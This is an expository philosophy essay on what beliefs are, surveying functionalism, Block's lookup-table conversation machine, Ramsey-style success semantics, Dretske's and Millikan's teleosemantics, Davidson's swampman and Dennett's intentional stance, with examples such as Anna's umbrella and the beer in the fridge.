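If physiologists find a neural state that plays the role of *y* in human beings, it follows from Lewis's definition that this state is the belief that it is raining. In Rudolfo the alien, the belief might be something else.

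Lewis takes from Wilfrid Sellars the story that our ancestors invented beliefs and desires to explain one another's behaviour. He calls the story a myth, but his working hypothesis is that mental words mean what they would have meant if it were true. He admits that he hasn't tested this hypothesis. His one piece of evidence is that the platitudes about belief can seem true by definition, and that this would explain why so many philosophers found behaviourism plausible. This evidence is fairly weak, since behaviourism might also have seemed plausible just because behaviour is how we usually find out what people believe.

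### What a belief's role includes

Functionalists usually define belief by four kinds of causal relation, which the woman looking for her keys can illustrate:

- Perception causes beliefs. If she sees the keys in the drawer, she tends to believe that they are there.
- Beliefs cause other beliefs through inference. If she also believes that the drawer is in the kitchen, she tends to conclude that the keys are in the kitchen.
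- Beliefs and desires together cause intentions. If she wants the keys, she tends to form the intention to open the drawer.
- Beliefs cause assertions. If someone asks her where the keys are and she wants to help, she tends to say "in the drawer".

Brian Loar worked out a detailed theory of this kind in *Mind and Meaning* (1981). He set out rules for how circumstances give rise to beliefs, how beliefs constrain one another, and how beliefs and desires lead to action. He then used Lewis's method to turn these rules into definitions. One natural constraint is that a person doesn't believe both a proposition and its negation. If Geraldine has conflicting beliefs about whether her son smokes marijuana, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think, this constraint can hold only most of the time.

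Functionalists can now explain how the woman believes that the keys are in the drawer when no keys were there to cause her belief. A belief's role includes only its typical causes, so a state with that role can have an unusual cause. A smoke alarm is still a smoke alarm when steam sets it off. The woman is in the state that seeing keys in the drawer would typically cause, but this morning habit caused it.

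Lewis's method could also make some errors impossible by definition. Suppose one of the platitudes is that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is, and that it is so central that states which violate it don't come close to fitting the story. If the state that usually plays the role of this belief then occurred in someone who wasn't in pain, it wouldn't be that belief. She wouldn't be in any other mental state either, because on Lewis's account either all mental terms refer to something or none do. Lewis neither accepts nor rejects these suppositions. But it is hard to accept that someone would have no mental states just because this one state occurred in her without pain, which is a good reason to doubt that the platitude is so central.

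### Block's table

Something could behave just like a thinker without having any states that play these roles. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes such a machine, which exchanges typed messages with a person for up to an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers who write down all the ones in which the machine's replies make sense. Each time the person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything the person types.

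Block attacked a behaviourist account of intelligence, using "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all. To make the account as strong as he could, he defined intelligence as a *capacity* to reply sensibly, because someone who is paralysed or uncooperative can still have that capacity. He also granted that we can say what counts as a sensible reply without using mental terms.

Block's example works for belief too. Suppose the person types that her keys are in the drawer, and twenty lines later asks where she should look for them. The machine types "In the drawer." A behaviourist who defines belief by what a thing would say has to accept that the machine believes the keys are in the drawer. Requiring the machine to go to the drawer as well wouldn't help. Block argues that a robot with suitable sense organs could receive only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, so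 programmers could also list its movements in advance.

Functionalists can deny that the machine believes anything about the keys. Telling a person where her keys are produces a state in her that can combine with various desires and other beliefs. The machine has only a record of the whole conversation, which it uses to find the next line. Its remarks about the keys agree with one another because the programmers made them agree. But the record is also an inner state with causes and effects, so functionalists can deny that it is a belief only if they require separate states for different beliefs and desires, as Lewis's formula does.

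This affects what we say when the machine gets something wrong. Suppose it types that Sydney is the capital of Australia because that is what Aunt Bertha would say. According to the behaviourist, the machine has a false belief about Australia. A functionalist can say that it has only printed a false sentence. Aunt Bertha may be mistaken, but the programmers who wrote the line might know that the capital is Canberra.

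One objection is that nobody could build such a table. Block considers a rough estimate on which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because behaviourists were analysing a concept. If being intelligent just *is* having a certain capacity, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, however big it would have to be. Block's argument seems right as an objection to a definition. The size of the table still helps to explain why behaviour is such good evidence of thought, since anything we are likely to meet that can converse this well must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations.

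Daniel Dennett suggested to Block amending the definition to require that an intelligent system also avoid explosive growth in the searching it has to do. Block points out that this is a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who adds it concedes his main point.

Others might object that people design every machine, so by this reasoning no machine could have any intelligence of its own. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could come up with its own puns, whereas a programmer thought of every pun in the table. But he doesn't think the table machine is unintelligent just because it has programmers. If its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, it would be no more intelligent, because it would still only be looking things up. Since nobody would have written that table, the example also helps against a behaviourist who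 says that the machine merely recites what others have written, and that reciting is different behaviour from answering.

Block's machine doesn't show that functionalism is true, and Block doubts that it is. In earlier work he imagined a robot run by tiny people who imitate the functional organisation of a human mind, and he suggested that it might have no mental life. Some functionalists answered that inner differences don't matter if they make no difference to what the robot would do. A functionalist who thinks that the table lacks beliefs can't give this answer, and has to say instead that the tiny people, unlike the table, have the right causal organisation. William Lycan defends the robot by pointing out that if we shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, we might find it just as absurd that the activity around us had anything to do with experience.

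### Does the belief explain the action?

On Lewis's definition, the belief that it is raining is partly *the state that makes people take umbrellas* if they want to stay dry. So if Anna takes her umbrella because she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, it can look as if she takes it because she is in states that make people take umbrellas. The worry is that explaining actions by beliefs is then no better than the explanation given by a would-be doctor in a Molière play, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep.

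Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, answers with the example of a magnet. Before anyone had a theory of electromagnetism, people knew magnets only by what they did. They could still explain why iron filings had moved towards a rock by saying that the rock was a magnet. The explanation was true, and it was informative because the filings might have moved for some other reason. Sayre-McCord calls such explanations "promissory", because they indicate what sort of thing to look for, on the assumption that a later theory could describe it properly. Physicists now have such a theory for magnets, but psychologists don't yet have one for beliefs.

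It may be true by definition that magnets tend to attract iron, but not that this rock is a magnet or that it moved these filings. Similarly, Anna might believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, but take the umbrella only because she has promised to return it to a friend. So we learn something when we hear that her belief and desire made her take it.

Sayre-McCord thinks the connection between belief and action is closer than a tendency. Suppose Isolde wants above all to see Tristan alone and believes slipping out unnoticed is the best way to do it. If she doesn't even set herself to slip out, he thinks we must have been wrong about what she wanted or believed. This makes it more important that something besides her action could show she has the belief.

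Lewis also answers that attributing a belief to Anna carries some general information about people. On his definition, she can believe something only if there are states that are connected in regular ways with perception, behaviour and one another. The claim that there are such states is substantive, because there might have been none.

Beliefs also have many effects besides the action we use them to explain. If Anna believes that it is raining, we expect her to bring in the washing and to tell a friend on the phone that it is wet out. If she does neither, we may have to look for another reason she took the umbrella. The dormitive virtue, by contrast, has no effects besides the sleep it is supposed to explain.

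None of this answers Luzon's complaint that the inner state doesn't cause the action in virtue of being a belief. But a functionalist can accept the complaint and still say that "because it was a magnet" was a good explanation.

### Do people think of beliefs as inner causes?

Lewis builds his definition from what everyone knows about the causes and effects of mental states, but people may not think of beliefs as inner causes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that nobody has provided evidence that they do. He says psychologists usually assume they do, and often cite Donald Davidson's argument that reasons are causes.

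Following the philosopher Ned Hall, Curry distinguishes what produces an event from what the event depends on. When a stone breaks a window, the impact produces the break, but the break also depends on the glass being brittle. Curry agrees with Ryle that people think of beliefs as something actions depend on, not as something that produces them. In his example, his niece admits to her mother that she did something wrong because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. She wouldn't have confessed without this belief. But when Curry mentions the belief, he is fitting her confession into a pattern that includes telling her mother everything important and feeling safe with her. He needn't be claiming anything about a mechanism in her head.

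Curry finds some support for this in psychology. People explain intentional actions differently from things that happen to someone. A boy may cry out because he feels a pain, or because he believes that crying out will get his mother's attention. People give the second explanation when they think he cried out on purpose. Curry also cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo (2010), in which people judged whether agents who acted intentionally had caused an outcome. They cared about whether the outcome depended on the agent, and gave little weight to whether a physical process connected the two.

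But Lombrozo's subjects were judging whether *agents* caused outcomes, not whether *beliefs* caused agents to act, so this is indirect evidence at best. Curry's stronger point is that researchers on belief attribution have not tested whether people think of beliefs as producing behaviour. He accepts that people may think this. Even if they don't, behaviour could still have inner causes.

Lewis could accept much of this, because he analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. The arrows in the toy theory might then mean only that one thing depends on another. If so, a pattern of dispositions might fit the platitudes about belief as well as a brain state does, and physiology alone wouldn't show that beliefs are brain states.

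A functionalist could reply that ordinary ideas about belief only help us find the thing, and that science can correct them. Sayre-McCord imagines explorers who warn one another about striped animals that fly around a cave and beep. A zoologist discovers that the animals have wrinkles rather than stripes, and that they climb the walls, fall off and let out a single beep, which echoes. The explorers had found real animals despite these mistakes. In the same way, beliefs might be inner causes even if ordinary people have never thought of them that way. But then the functionalist is predicting what psychology will discover, and can no longer claim, as Lewis does, to be saying what our words already mean. The prediction might also fail. Sayre-McCord also supposes that the animals turn out to be a mixture of squirrels, cats and rats, in which case it isn't clear that the explorers had found a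 kind of animal at all. Jenson suspects something similar about belief.

### The hose at the window

One dry morning, water from a window cleaner's hose runs down Anna's window, and she picks up her umbrella. A functionalist will say that she falsely believes it is raining, because she is in the state that rain typically causes, although today the hose caused it.

The toy theory seems to support this verdict only because its first sentence mentions rain. We could just as truly have written that water running down a window tends to cause the same state. If Anna believed only that water was running down the window, she would be right. We can add more of the state's causes and effects. For example, Anna would say "It's raining", and she would change her mind if she saw the window cleaner. But we would still know only what puts her into the state or takes her out of it, and what she does while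 she is in it. Both rain and hoses put her in this state, so we still need a reason to say that only rain would make her belief true. Loar treated the question of when a belief is true as separate from its role, and answered it by looking at how reliably people's beliefs indicate the way things are.

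## Ramsey's chicken: false belief as the source of failed action

Anna picks up her umbrella when a window cleaner's hose wets her window. The hose, not rain, caused the state that makes her do this, but rain would make the umbrella worth carrying. If it doesn't rain, she will carry it around all day for nothing. So perhaps we can decide what she believes by asking what would have to be true for her actions to succeed, rather than what caused her state.

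The idea comes from Frank Ramsey's paper in the symposium *Facts and Propositions*, to which G. E. Moore replied (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey imagines a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey suggests that we might call any actions a belief that *p* if they are useful when, and only when, *p* is true. The belief is true if the actions are useful.

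This gives a simple account of error. Bertrand Russell had pointed out that judging that Caesar died in his bed can't be a relation between a person and the fact that he did, because there is no such fact. The chicken's false belief consists in doing something that would have been useful if the caterpillars had been poisonous, so it doesn't have to be a relation to poison that isn't there.

Ramsey used usefulness only to explain what makes someone's judgement a judgement that Caesar was murdered, rather than that something else happened. He was not claiming that a true belief is just a useful one. He thought truth itself needs no theory, because to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is only to say that Caesar was murdered. He then put the chicken aside, because he wanted to discuss beliefs that people express in words. He held that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions to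 which asserting it would lead, or more generally on its causes and effects. He was sure of this, but "of nothing more definite".

### The beer in the fridge

Later philosophers extended the idea to every belief. Their theory, success semantics, is that the condition under which actions based on a belief succeed determines the belief's content. An action succeeds if it gets the agent what she wanted. In "Success Semantics" (1990), as quoted by Nanay (2012) in *Success semantics*, J. T. Whyte stated the general principle that a belief is true under the condition that "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire" when the agent does what the belief and that desire would together cause her to do.

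Ramsey's chicken just avoids caterpillars, but Whyte's believer has an inner state that leads to different actions depending on what she wants. Suppose a woman has a state that sends her to the fridge when she is thirsty. If she wanted to hide the beer from her brother, the same state would make her lock the fridge. Whether these actions succeed depends on what is in the fridge.

| Where things are | Thirsty, she goes to the fridge for a drink | Wanting to hide the beer, she locks the fridge |
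|---|---|---|
| The beer is in the fridge | succeeds | succeeds |
| Lemonade is in the fridge and the beer is in the garage | succeeds | fails |
| The fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage | fails | fails |

Both actions succeed only if the beer is in the fridge, so that is what she believes. If we had considered only her thirst, we might have said she believed there was something to drink in the fridge.

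Anna's umbrella also shows why the principle mentions *any* desire. If she only wants to stay dry, taking an umbrella will satisfy that desire even on a dry day. But if she wanted to do penance as Samuel Johnson did, the same state would cause her to go out bareheaded and wait for a shower, and her desire would be satisfied only if it rained, since the hose would not be enough.

The word "would" also matters, because Price never did anything that depended on whether Vladivostok is a large town. But if he had wanted to win a bet about it, he would have bet that it was large, and he would have won only if it was.

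### Four trips to the fridge

A much simpler claim would be that a belief is false if and only if the action it leads to fails. We can test this on four occasions when the woman believes there is beer in the fridge and goes to get some because she is thirsty.

| What happens | Her belief | Her action | What the simple claim implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds the beer and drinks it | true | succeeds | true |
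| She finds an empty shelf | false | fails | false |
| She finds lemonade, which quenches her thirst | false | succeeds | true |
| She finds the beer but can't open it, because the opener isn't in the drawer where she thought it was | true | fails | false |

The simple claim gives the wrong answer about the lemonade and the missing opener, so the success or failure of the action is not enough to show whether this belief is true or false.

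Whyte's principle can handle the lemonade case because it also applies to other desires the woman might have had. Lemonade satisfies her thirst, but if she had locked the fridge to keep the beer from her brother, he would have found the beer in the garage. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, describes a luckier case, in which someone believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. If he also wanted a friend to catch the train and told her to be there at five, she would miss it, assuming her watch was right.

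Some false beliefs are useful for reasons other than luck. A man who wrongly believes that he won't be injured in a coming fight may fight better as a result and win, as he wanted. But if he also wants to be able to treat any wounds, the same belief will lead him to leave his bandages at home.

Not every sensible action depends on a belief being true. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of rain may stay home because she doesn't want to risk a wet picnic. She gets what she wants whether or not it rains. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) therefore apply the principle only to full beliefs. They add that we can't say how strongly someone believes something until we know what she believes, so Ramsey's way of measuring degrees of belief depends on an account of this kind.

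The case of the missing opener needs a different answer. The woman's belief about the beer was true, but her action failed because another of her beliefs was false. Simon Blackburn raises the general worry that even someone who has a fact right may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect what she does.

The usual reply is to start with all the beliefs behind an action and work out what each contributes by comparing actions. In the woman's case:

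- Drinking the beer succeeds if the beer is in the fridge *and* the opener is in the drawer.
- Locking the fridge to hide the beer succeeds if the beer is in the fridge *and* her brother has no key.

Her state plays a part in both actions, and the condition they share is that the beer is in the fridge. We can identify her belief about the opener in the same way, by comparing the first action with opening a bottle of lemonade she has just bought. Nanay compares the method to solving simultaneous equations. It correctly implies that the woman who couldn't open her beer was wrong about the opener but right about the beer.

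### Ignorance and error

Suppose now that the beer is in the fridge, the opener is in the drawer, and everything else the woman believes is true, but the fridge door has frozen shut. She has never thought about frozen doors. Her action fails, and no false belief seems to explain it.

Robert Brandom raised this problem in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994), where he wrote that "ignorance is no less a threat than error". When a man can't lift his glass because someone has glued it to the table, his attempt shows that he didn't believe it was glued down, but not that he believed it wasn't.

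Whyte answers that people who act also believe that nothing will get in the way. If the woman believes this, she has a false belief after all, and if all her beliefs including this one are true, she will get her drink. Nanay objects that there are two ways to define this "no-impediment belief", and neither gives Whyte everything he needs. If it is whatever belief she needs to be motivated to go to the fridge, it may be only the belief that she has a chance of getting a drink, since people often try things they aren't sure they can do. That belief can be true when she fails. If we instead define it as whatever belief has to be true, along with her others, for her to succeed, then it is true by definition that she will succeed if all her beliefs are true, and we have learned nothing about what she believes.

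González de Prado Salas thinks that the second half of this objection is too quick. Even if each action comes with a belief that guarantees its success by definition, we can still compare the different actions that a given belief leads to and see what they have in common. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the first half of Nanay's objection, that people don't seem to have such beliefs.

The more general objection is that success semantics implies that every failure is due to a false belief. John Perry complained that this attributes far too many beliefs to people. If a man reached for a glass of water on the moon, the water might fly into his face. But it would be odd to say that whenever he reaches for a glass on earth, he believes that gravity is the right strength.

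Dokic and Engel answer that most of these beliefs are implicit, meaning that the man would be justified in forming them if he considered the matter. They compare action with knowledge. Someone who sees that it is raining is in a position to know that her eyes are working, though she didn't have to check them first. Similarly, someone who succeeds in lifting a glass is in a position to know that nobody has glued it to the table. He doesn't need this knowledge before he acts, because he can get it from acting.

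This account is plausible for people who succeed, but the problem was about people who fail. González de Prado Salas points out that a man who has just failed to lift his glass cannot know that it isn't stuck. If anything, he has evidence that it is. So he lacks the implicit belief that Dokic and Engel describe, and that belief can't explain his failure by being false. The reply also risks erasing the difference between believing something false and having no belief on the matter. The man was surprised by something he had never considered, and we would not ordinarily say that he had been wrong about the glue.

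### What counts as getting what you want

Whyte's principle defines beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so it needs an account of what fulfils a desire. If a desire is fulfilled by whatever an action based on it would bring about provided that the agent's beliefs are true, the account is circular. Lewis's method of defining several states at once doesn't help much, because two principles that define belief and desire only in terms of each other tell us very little about either.

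Whyte proposed to start with some basic desires and define their fulfilment without mentioning belief. When a woman who wants cherries eats some, her desire goes away, and next time she wants cherries she is more likely to do whatever got them for her. A blow to the stomach might also end her desire, but it wouldn't make her more likely to seek a blow the next time she wanted cherries. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, a discussion of the proposal, gives another example, a hungry person who loses her appetite after a glass of sour milk. It also notes that Fred Dretske had offered a similar account in 1988.

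Whyte saw two difficulties. If someone slips cherries into the woman's handbag without her noticing, she has the cherries she wanted, but this doesn't reinforce anything she did. And if she wants real cherries but can't tell them from imitations, the imitations may satisfy her just as real ones would. He therefore added that the outcome must go on having its effects on her however much her perception improves. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007) that we can't say what would count as an improvement without assuming what she wants. This seems fair, since the ability to tell real cherries from imitations is relevant only because she wants real cherries. An ability to see subatomic particles would be no use to her.

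One way to repair the account is to start with urges, such as thirst or a craving for a certain taste, which an experience can satisfy whether or not the person has any beliefs about it. We could then define simple beliefs by the conditions under which they help her satisfy these urges, and use those beliefs to define more complicated desires. This avoids the problem with the handbag, since a craving for a taste goes away only when she tastes something. But we would still have much to explain before we could define wanting justice, or wanting one's grandchildren to be happy after one is dead. Dokic and Engel doubt that anyone can say what desires are for independently of belief.

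Blackburn agrees that truth doesn't guarantee success, but proposes that it helps to *explain* success when it occurs. His definition, as González de Prado Salas reports it, applies to the parts of a thought rather than to whole beliefs. An element of the woman's thinking refers to the beer if the actions based on it, when they succeed, typically do so at least partly because of something about the beer. A frozen fridge door is no longer a counterexample, since the definition covers only successful actions. He also doesn't need a formula for what would satisfy each possible desire. But he still needs to tell success from failure, and typical success from luck, and it is not clear how he can do this without already knowing what she wanted and what she thought.

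### Reaching for an apple

Nanay's view stays closer to Ramsey's example of the chicken. He thinks success semantics fails for beliefs but works for the simpler states that directly guide our movements. A person reaching for an apple has to represent its position, size and weight, or she won't know where to put her hand, how wide to open it or how hard to lift.

Nanay uses a science-museum demonstration to show that these states are not beliefs. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and learn after several tries to throw a ball into a basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and gradually recover their aim. The state that guides the throw must be changing as they recover, but they can see the basket clearly and believe the same things about it throughout.

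Nanay also gives up the guarantee of success. Representing the apple's position correctly makes someone more likely to grasp it, whatever else is in her mind, though the apple could still explode when she touches it. Roughly, the correctness condition of such a state is the condition that makes the action it immediately guides more likely to succeed. If Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, the state that guides her hand would be the same if she wanted to slap Cary Grant, who was the same man. Nanay accepts this, because guiding her hand only requires representing where the face is. It would be an awkward result for a theory of belief, since Judy may well believe that Cary Grant is standing in front of her without believing that Archibald Leach is.

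González de Prado Salas thinks that even this modest version allows too many answers. Suppose a frog shoots its tongue at a fly. Nine times in ten it hits a fly at the spot it aims for, and once in ten a gust of wind deflects its tongue and it hits one slightly to the right. If the fly might otherwise be almost anywhere, the frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right than if it isn't. It is also more likely to succeed if the fly is in the northern hemisphere, assuming the frog is. But the frog represents neither of these conditions. Choosing the condition that raises the probability of success most doesn't help, because that condition would also include things the frog doesn't represent, such as there being no wind and no leaf about to fall in the way.

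### Obstacles that won't drop out

González de Prado's main argument is that this problem affects success semantics in general. He grants for the sake of argument that people somehow represent the absence of every obstacle. We would then have to separate what someone believes from everything else that must be true for her to succeed, and he doubts that we can.

Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If she puts fresh pasta in, she will succeed only if the water is boiling and the pasta isn't rotten. If she instead uses the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, rotten pasta won't matter, but very salty water will, though it wouldn't hurt the pasta. Comparing the two actions therefore eliminates the conditions about pasta and salt. It leaves the condition that the water is boiling, but also the condition that the air pressure isn't very low, since the water would then boil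 at too low a temperature for either action to succeed. We could look for a third action that low pressure wouldn't affect, but all three may share another obstacle, and the same problem could arise with each action we add.

Real people have only so many dispositions to act, so a defender who keeps going may run out of them before every such condition has dropped out. González de Prado Salas gives the example of someone in the eleventh century, who could certainly have had beliefs about chairs but may have had no idea what to do with one in zero gravity. If we invent further actions for her, what we say she believes will depend on which ones we invent. Brandom considered another method, removing any condition that actions based on *other* beliefs also need, but this would remove too much, since other beliefs may share part of the content of the belief in question.

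He concludes that truth and success are closely connected, but that we probably can't derive the content of an individual belief from the conditions under which actions succeed. The exception would be a belief such as "if I try to drink from this glass now, I'll manage it". Some of his evidence is fanciful, such as wizards who cast spells on exactly the actions someone would perform. In practice we can easily tell whether the cook thinks that the water is boiling or that there are no wizards about, because we treat the boiling water as relevant and the wizards as background. A definition of belief has to explain what makes that division correct.

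### Bacteria that swim the wrong way

Some philosophers try to get this division from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, because past hearts that pumped well helped animals survive and reproduce. On this view, pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. If some inner states have the function of representing things, an error may be a failure of the same kind.

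Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) uses the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards towards the north in the northern hemisphere. Northern bacteria swim down in that direction, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is poisonous to them. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, its magnets direct it up towards the surface, where the oxygen kills it. Microbiologists have since found some northern bacteria that swim south, but Dretske's argument doesn't depend on every species following his pattern.

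We could say that the transplanted bacterium has made a mistake about where the safe water is. Dretske noticed that we could also say its magnet's function is just to show the direction of the magnetic field. In that case the magnet is working perfectly, and the bacterium dies because of where someone put it. The same question came up with Anna and the hose, where the wet window corresponds to the magnetic field and rain corresponds to safe water.

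Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at how the organism uses it, not at what produces it. The bacterium's swimming mechanism did its job in the past only when the magnet pointed towards water without oxygen, whatever turned the magnet. So the magnet represents the direction of safe water, and in the North Atlantic it misrepresents that direction. Millikan calls the conditions under which a system has done what natural selection preserved it for "Normal". She capitalises the word because these conditions need not be usual; hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, for example, although that is their function.

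David Papineau applies a similar idea to human beliefs. As Dokic and Engel describe his view, the primary purpose of a belief is to produce actions that will satisfy desires if the belief is true. A belief can also have a secondary purpose. For example, the false belief that one won't be injured may exist because it makes people fight bravely, but Papineau doesn't conclude that the belief is true whenever it has this effect. He uses success semantics to pick out the primary purpose, so he needs Whyte's principle as well as biology. Whyte replied that the principle is then sufficient without any mention of natural selection.

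Appealing to biology doesn't automatically remove González de Prado's difficulty either. The ancestors of the bacteria survived only in water that was not too hot, but the magnet does not represent the temperature. Millikan can reply that when the magnet points in a different direction, safe water has to be in a different direction for the swimming to work, whereas the temperature the bacterium needs stays the same. This reply works well for magnets and for frogs aiming at flies. It is less clear how to apply it to a belief such as that the water in the pot is boiling, because that belief isn't one of a neat range of positions, as the magnet's direction is.

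Dretske instead thought that the bacterium was too simple for there to be a definite answer, and that real misrepresentation requires more than one way of detecting the same thing. An animal might recognise a predator by sight or by smell, and go into the same inner state either way. We then have less reason to say that the state represents just the look or just the smell. If the animal can learn, we can't say that the state represents "this look or that smell" either, because the animal will keep adding new signs and no fixed list will include them all.

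### What the chicken learned

Luzon complained that, on functionalist theories, an inner state may cause an action but not because it is a belief that something is so. Dretske took this worry seriously and illustrated it in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else or nothing.

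Dretske answers by distinguishing what sets off a movement from what connected the inner state to it. If a man presses a key and his computer restarts, the key press set off the restart, but an engineer may have set up the connection years ago. Dretske thinks an inner state's meaning can explain how the state came to control movement, even if it doesn't explain why the movement occurred at a particular moment.

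Suppose the sight of certain caterpillars puts Ramsey's chicken into an inner state that at first has no influence on what it eats. After the chicken eats several of these caterpillars and gets sick, the state makes it turn away from them. The state gained this control *because* it was correlated with poisonous caterpillars, so on Dretske's account it acquired the function of indicating them. When the chicken later sees a harmless caterpillar with the same markings, it goes into the same state, which now fails to perform its function. The chicken falsely believes that the caterpillar is poisonous.

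This account sharply distinguishes the chicken, which turns away because of something that happened to it, from the bacterium, which inherited its magnet. Natural selection can explain why bacteria with such magnets exist, but Dretske denied that it explains, in the way he needed, why this *particular* bacterium's magnet steers it. He therefore didn't think that inherited reflexes amount to acting on beliefs.

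The best-known objection uses an imaginary duplicate. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson supposes that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, rearranges its molecules into an exact copy of him. If the lightning instead copied the woman who wants a beer, the copy would be thirsty, walk to the fridge and stare at the empty shelf. But it would have learned nothing and have no ancestors, so none of its states would have a function of the kind Dretske or Millikan describes. On their accounts, it would have no beliefs, so it couldn't have been mistaken about the beer.

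The objection also affects what Dretske says about explanation. The same physical states produce the same movements in the woman and in her copy, so what her state means seems to add nothing to the explanation of her walk to the fridge. Dretske can answer that the meaning explains why her state controls her walking, whereas in the copy lightning explains this. That difference is real, but when we ask why she went to the fridge, we usually want to know what she was aiming to do this evening, not how her state came to control her walking.

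Millikan accepts that a duplicate without a history would have no beliefs. Papineau adds that the theory is a claim about what beliefs have turned out to be, like the discovery that water is H₂O. If a liquid with a different chemistry would not be water even if it looked like water, an accidental duplicate need not have beliefs even if it behaves like a believer. This defence is reasonable for anyone who offers the theory as a scientific discovery, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what we *mean* when we say that the woman thought there was beer in the fridge.

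Whyte's principle implies the opposite, because it makes belief depend on what the copy would do, not on where the copy came from. If the copy wanted to hide the beer, it would lock the fridge, and it would get what it wanted only if the beer was inside. So as soon as the copy exists, it falsely believes that there is beer in the fridge. On Dretske's account, it would not have this belief until it had learned something. If the copy's brother met it in the kitchen and knew nothing about the lightning, he would say that it had looked in the fridge because it thought there was beer there. He would also rightly expect it to try the garage if he mentioned seeing some bottles there.

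## The dog at the wrong tree: belief as what makes behaviour intelligible

The copy's brother can say what it thinks without knowing where it came from or what is going on inside it. We do the same with animals. Norman Malcolm, an American follower of Wittgenstein, gave a well-known example in "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972–73). A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see it swerve. It rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

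Malcolm thought the people at the window would be right. He denied only that the thought "the cat went up the oak" had occurred to the dog, as it might to a person. On Malcolm's reading, Descartes meant thoughts of this kind when he said that animals don't think.

The cat isn't in the oak, so nothing about the oak makes it true that the dog thinks the cat is there. Interpretationists say it is true because attributing the belief is the best way to make sense of what the dog does. The two most prominent interpretationists, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, disagree about the dog. Dennett is happy to say that it has a false belief, while Davidson argues that it can't have beliefs because it can't talk.

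### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways, or stances, of predicting what something will do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief illustrates each with an example. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics to predict, say, that a diver will follow a parabola down to the water. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as it is supposed to, as when we expect a jogger's pulse to rise as she runs uphill because we know what hearts do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. If Heddy is boarding up her windows, stocking up on food and making phone calls, we can say that she believes a hurricane may be coming. These activities have almost nothing in common physically, but the belief connects them and lets us guess what she will do next.

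In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett set out how to use the intentional stance:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it has been and what it could perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs.
4. Predict that it will do what would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

The dog saw the cat run towards the oak and then lost sight of it, and cats that dogs chase often climb trees. So the dog ought to believe that the cat is up the oak. It wants the cat, so we predict that it will stay at the oak, look up and ignore the maple. The method correctly attributes a false belief to the dog without special adjustment, because a rational agent who had seen only what the dog saw would have made the same mistake.

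According to Dennett, for a system to believe a proposition is just for its behaviour to fit a pattern that we can capture effectively by taking the intentional stance and attributing that belief, and to be hard to predict from the physical and design stances. Without the second condition, a lectern would have beliefs. We could say that it believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, and we would always predict correctly that it wouldn't move, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs to it.

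This definition may look circular, since it mentions attributing beliefs. Dennett could answer that in the second step we choose which propositions to write down using only what the dog could perceive and what that is evidence for. But "perceive", "evidence" and "rational" are not words from physics, so Dennett hasn't given the definition that behaviourists wanted. He has replaced their list of typical behaviour with a standard of good sense, and we need to understand that standard before we can see the pattern.

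### Dots and gliders

If we can see a pattern in behaviour only by assuming rationality, we might be reading it into the behaviour, as we see a face in a cloud. Dennett answered this worry in "Real Patterns" (1991). He described a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row starts with ten black dots and alternates them with ten white ones, so the picture shows a series of bars. He then considered copies in which some proportion of the dots, chosen at random, had the wrong colour.

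We can describe any such picture by going through all 900 dots and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, which takes 900 digits. If only one dot in a hundred is wrong, we can describe the picture much more briefly by stating the rule for the bars and listing the nine exceptions. Ten binary digits are enough to specify the position of any dot, so the list takes 90 digits. If one dot in ten is wrong, a simple list of exceptions takes 900 digits, which saves nothing unless we find a more compact way to record them. If half the dots are wrong, the bars have disappeared and no method is likely to shorten the description.

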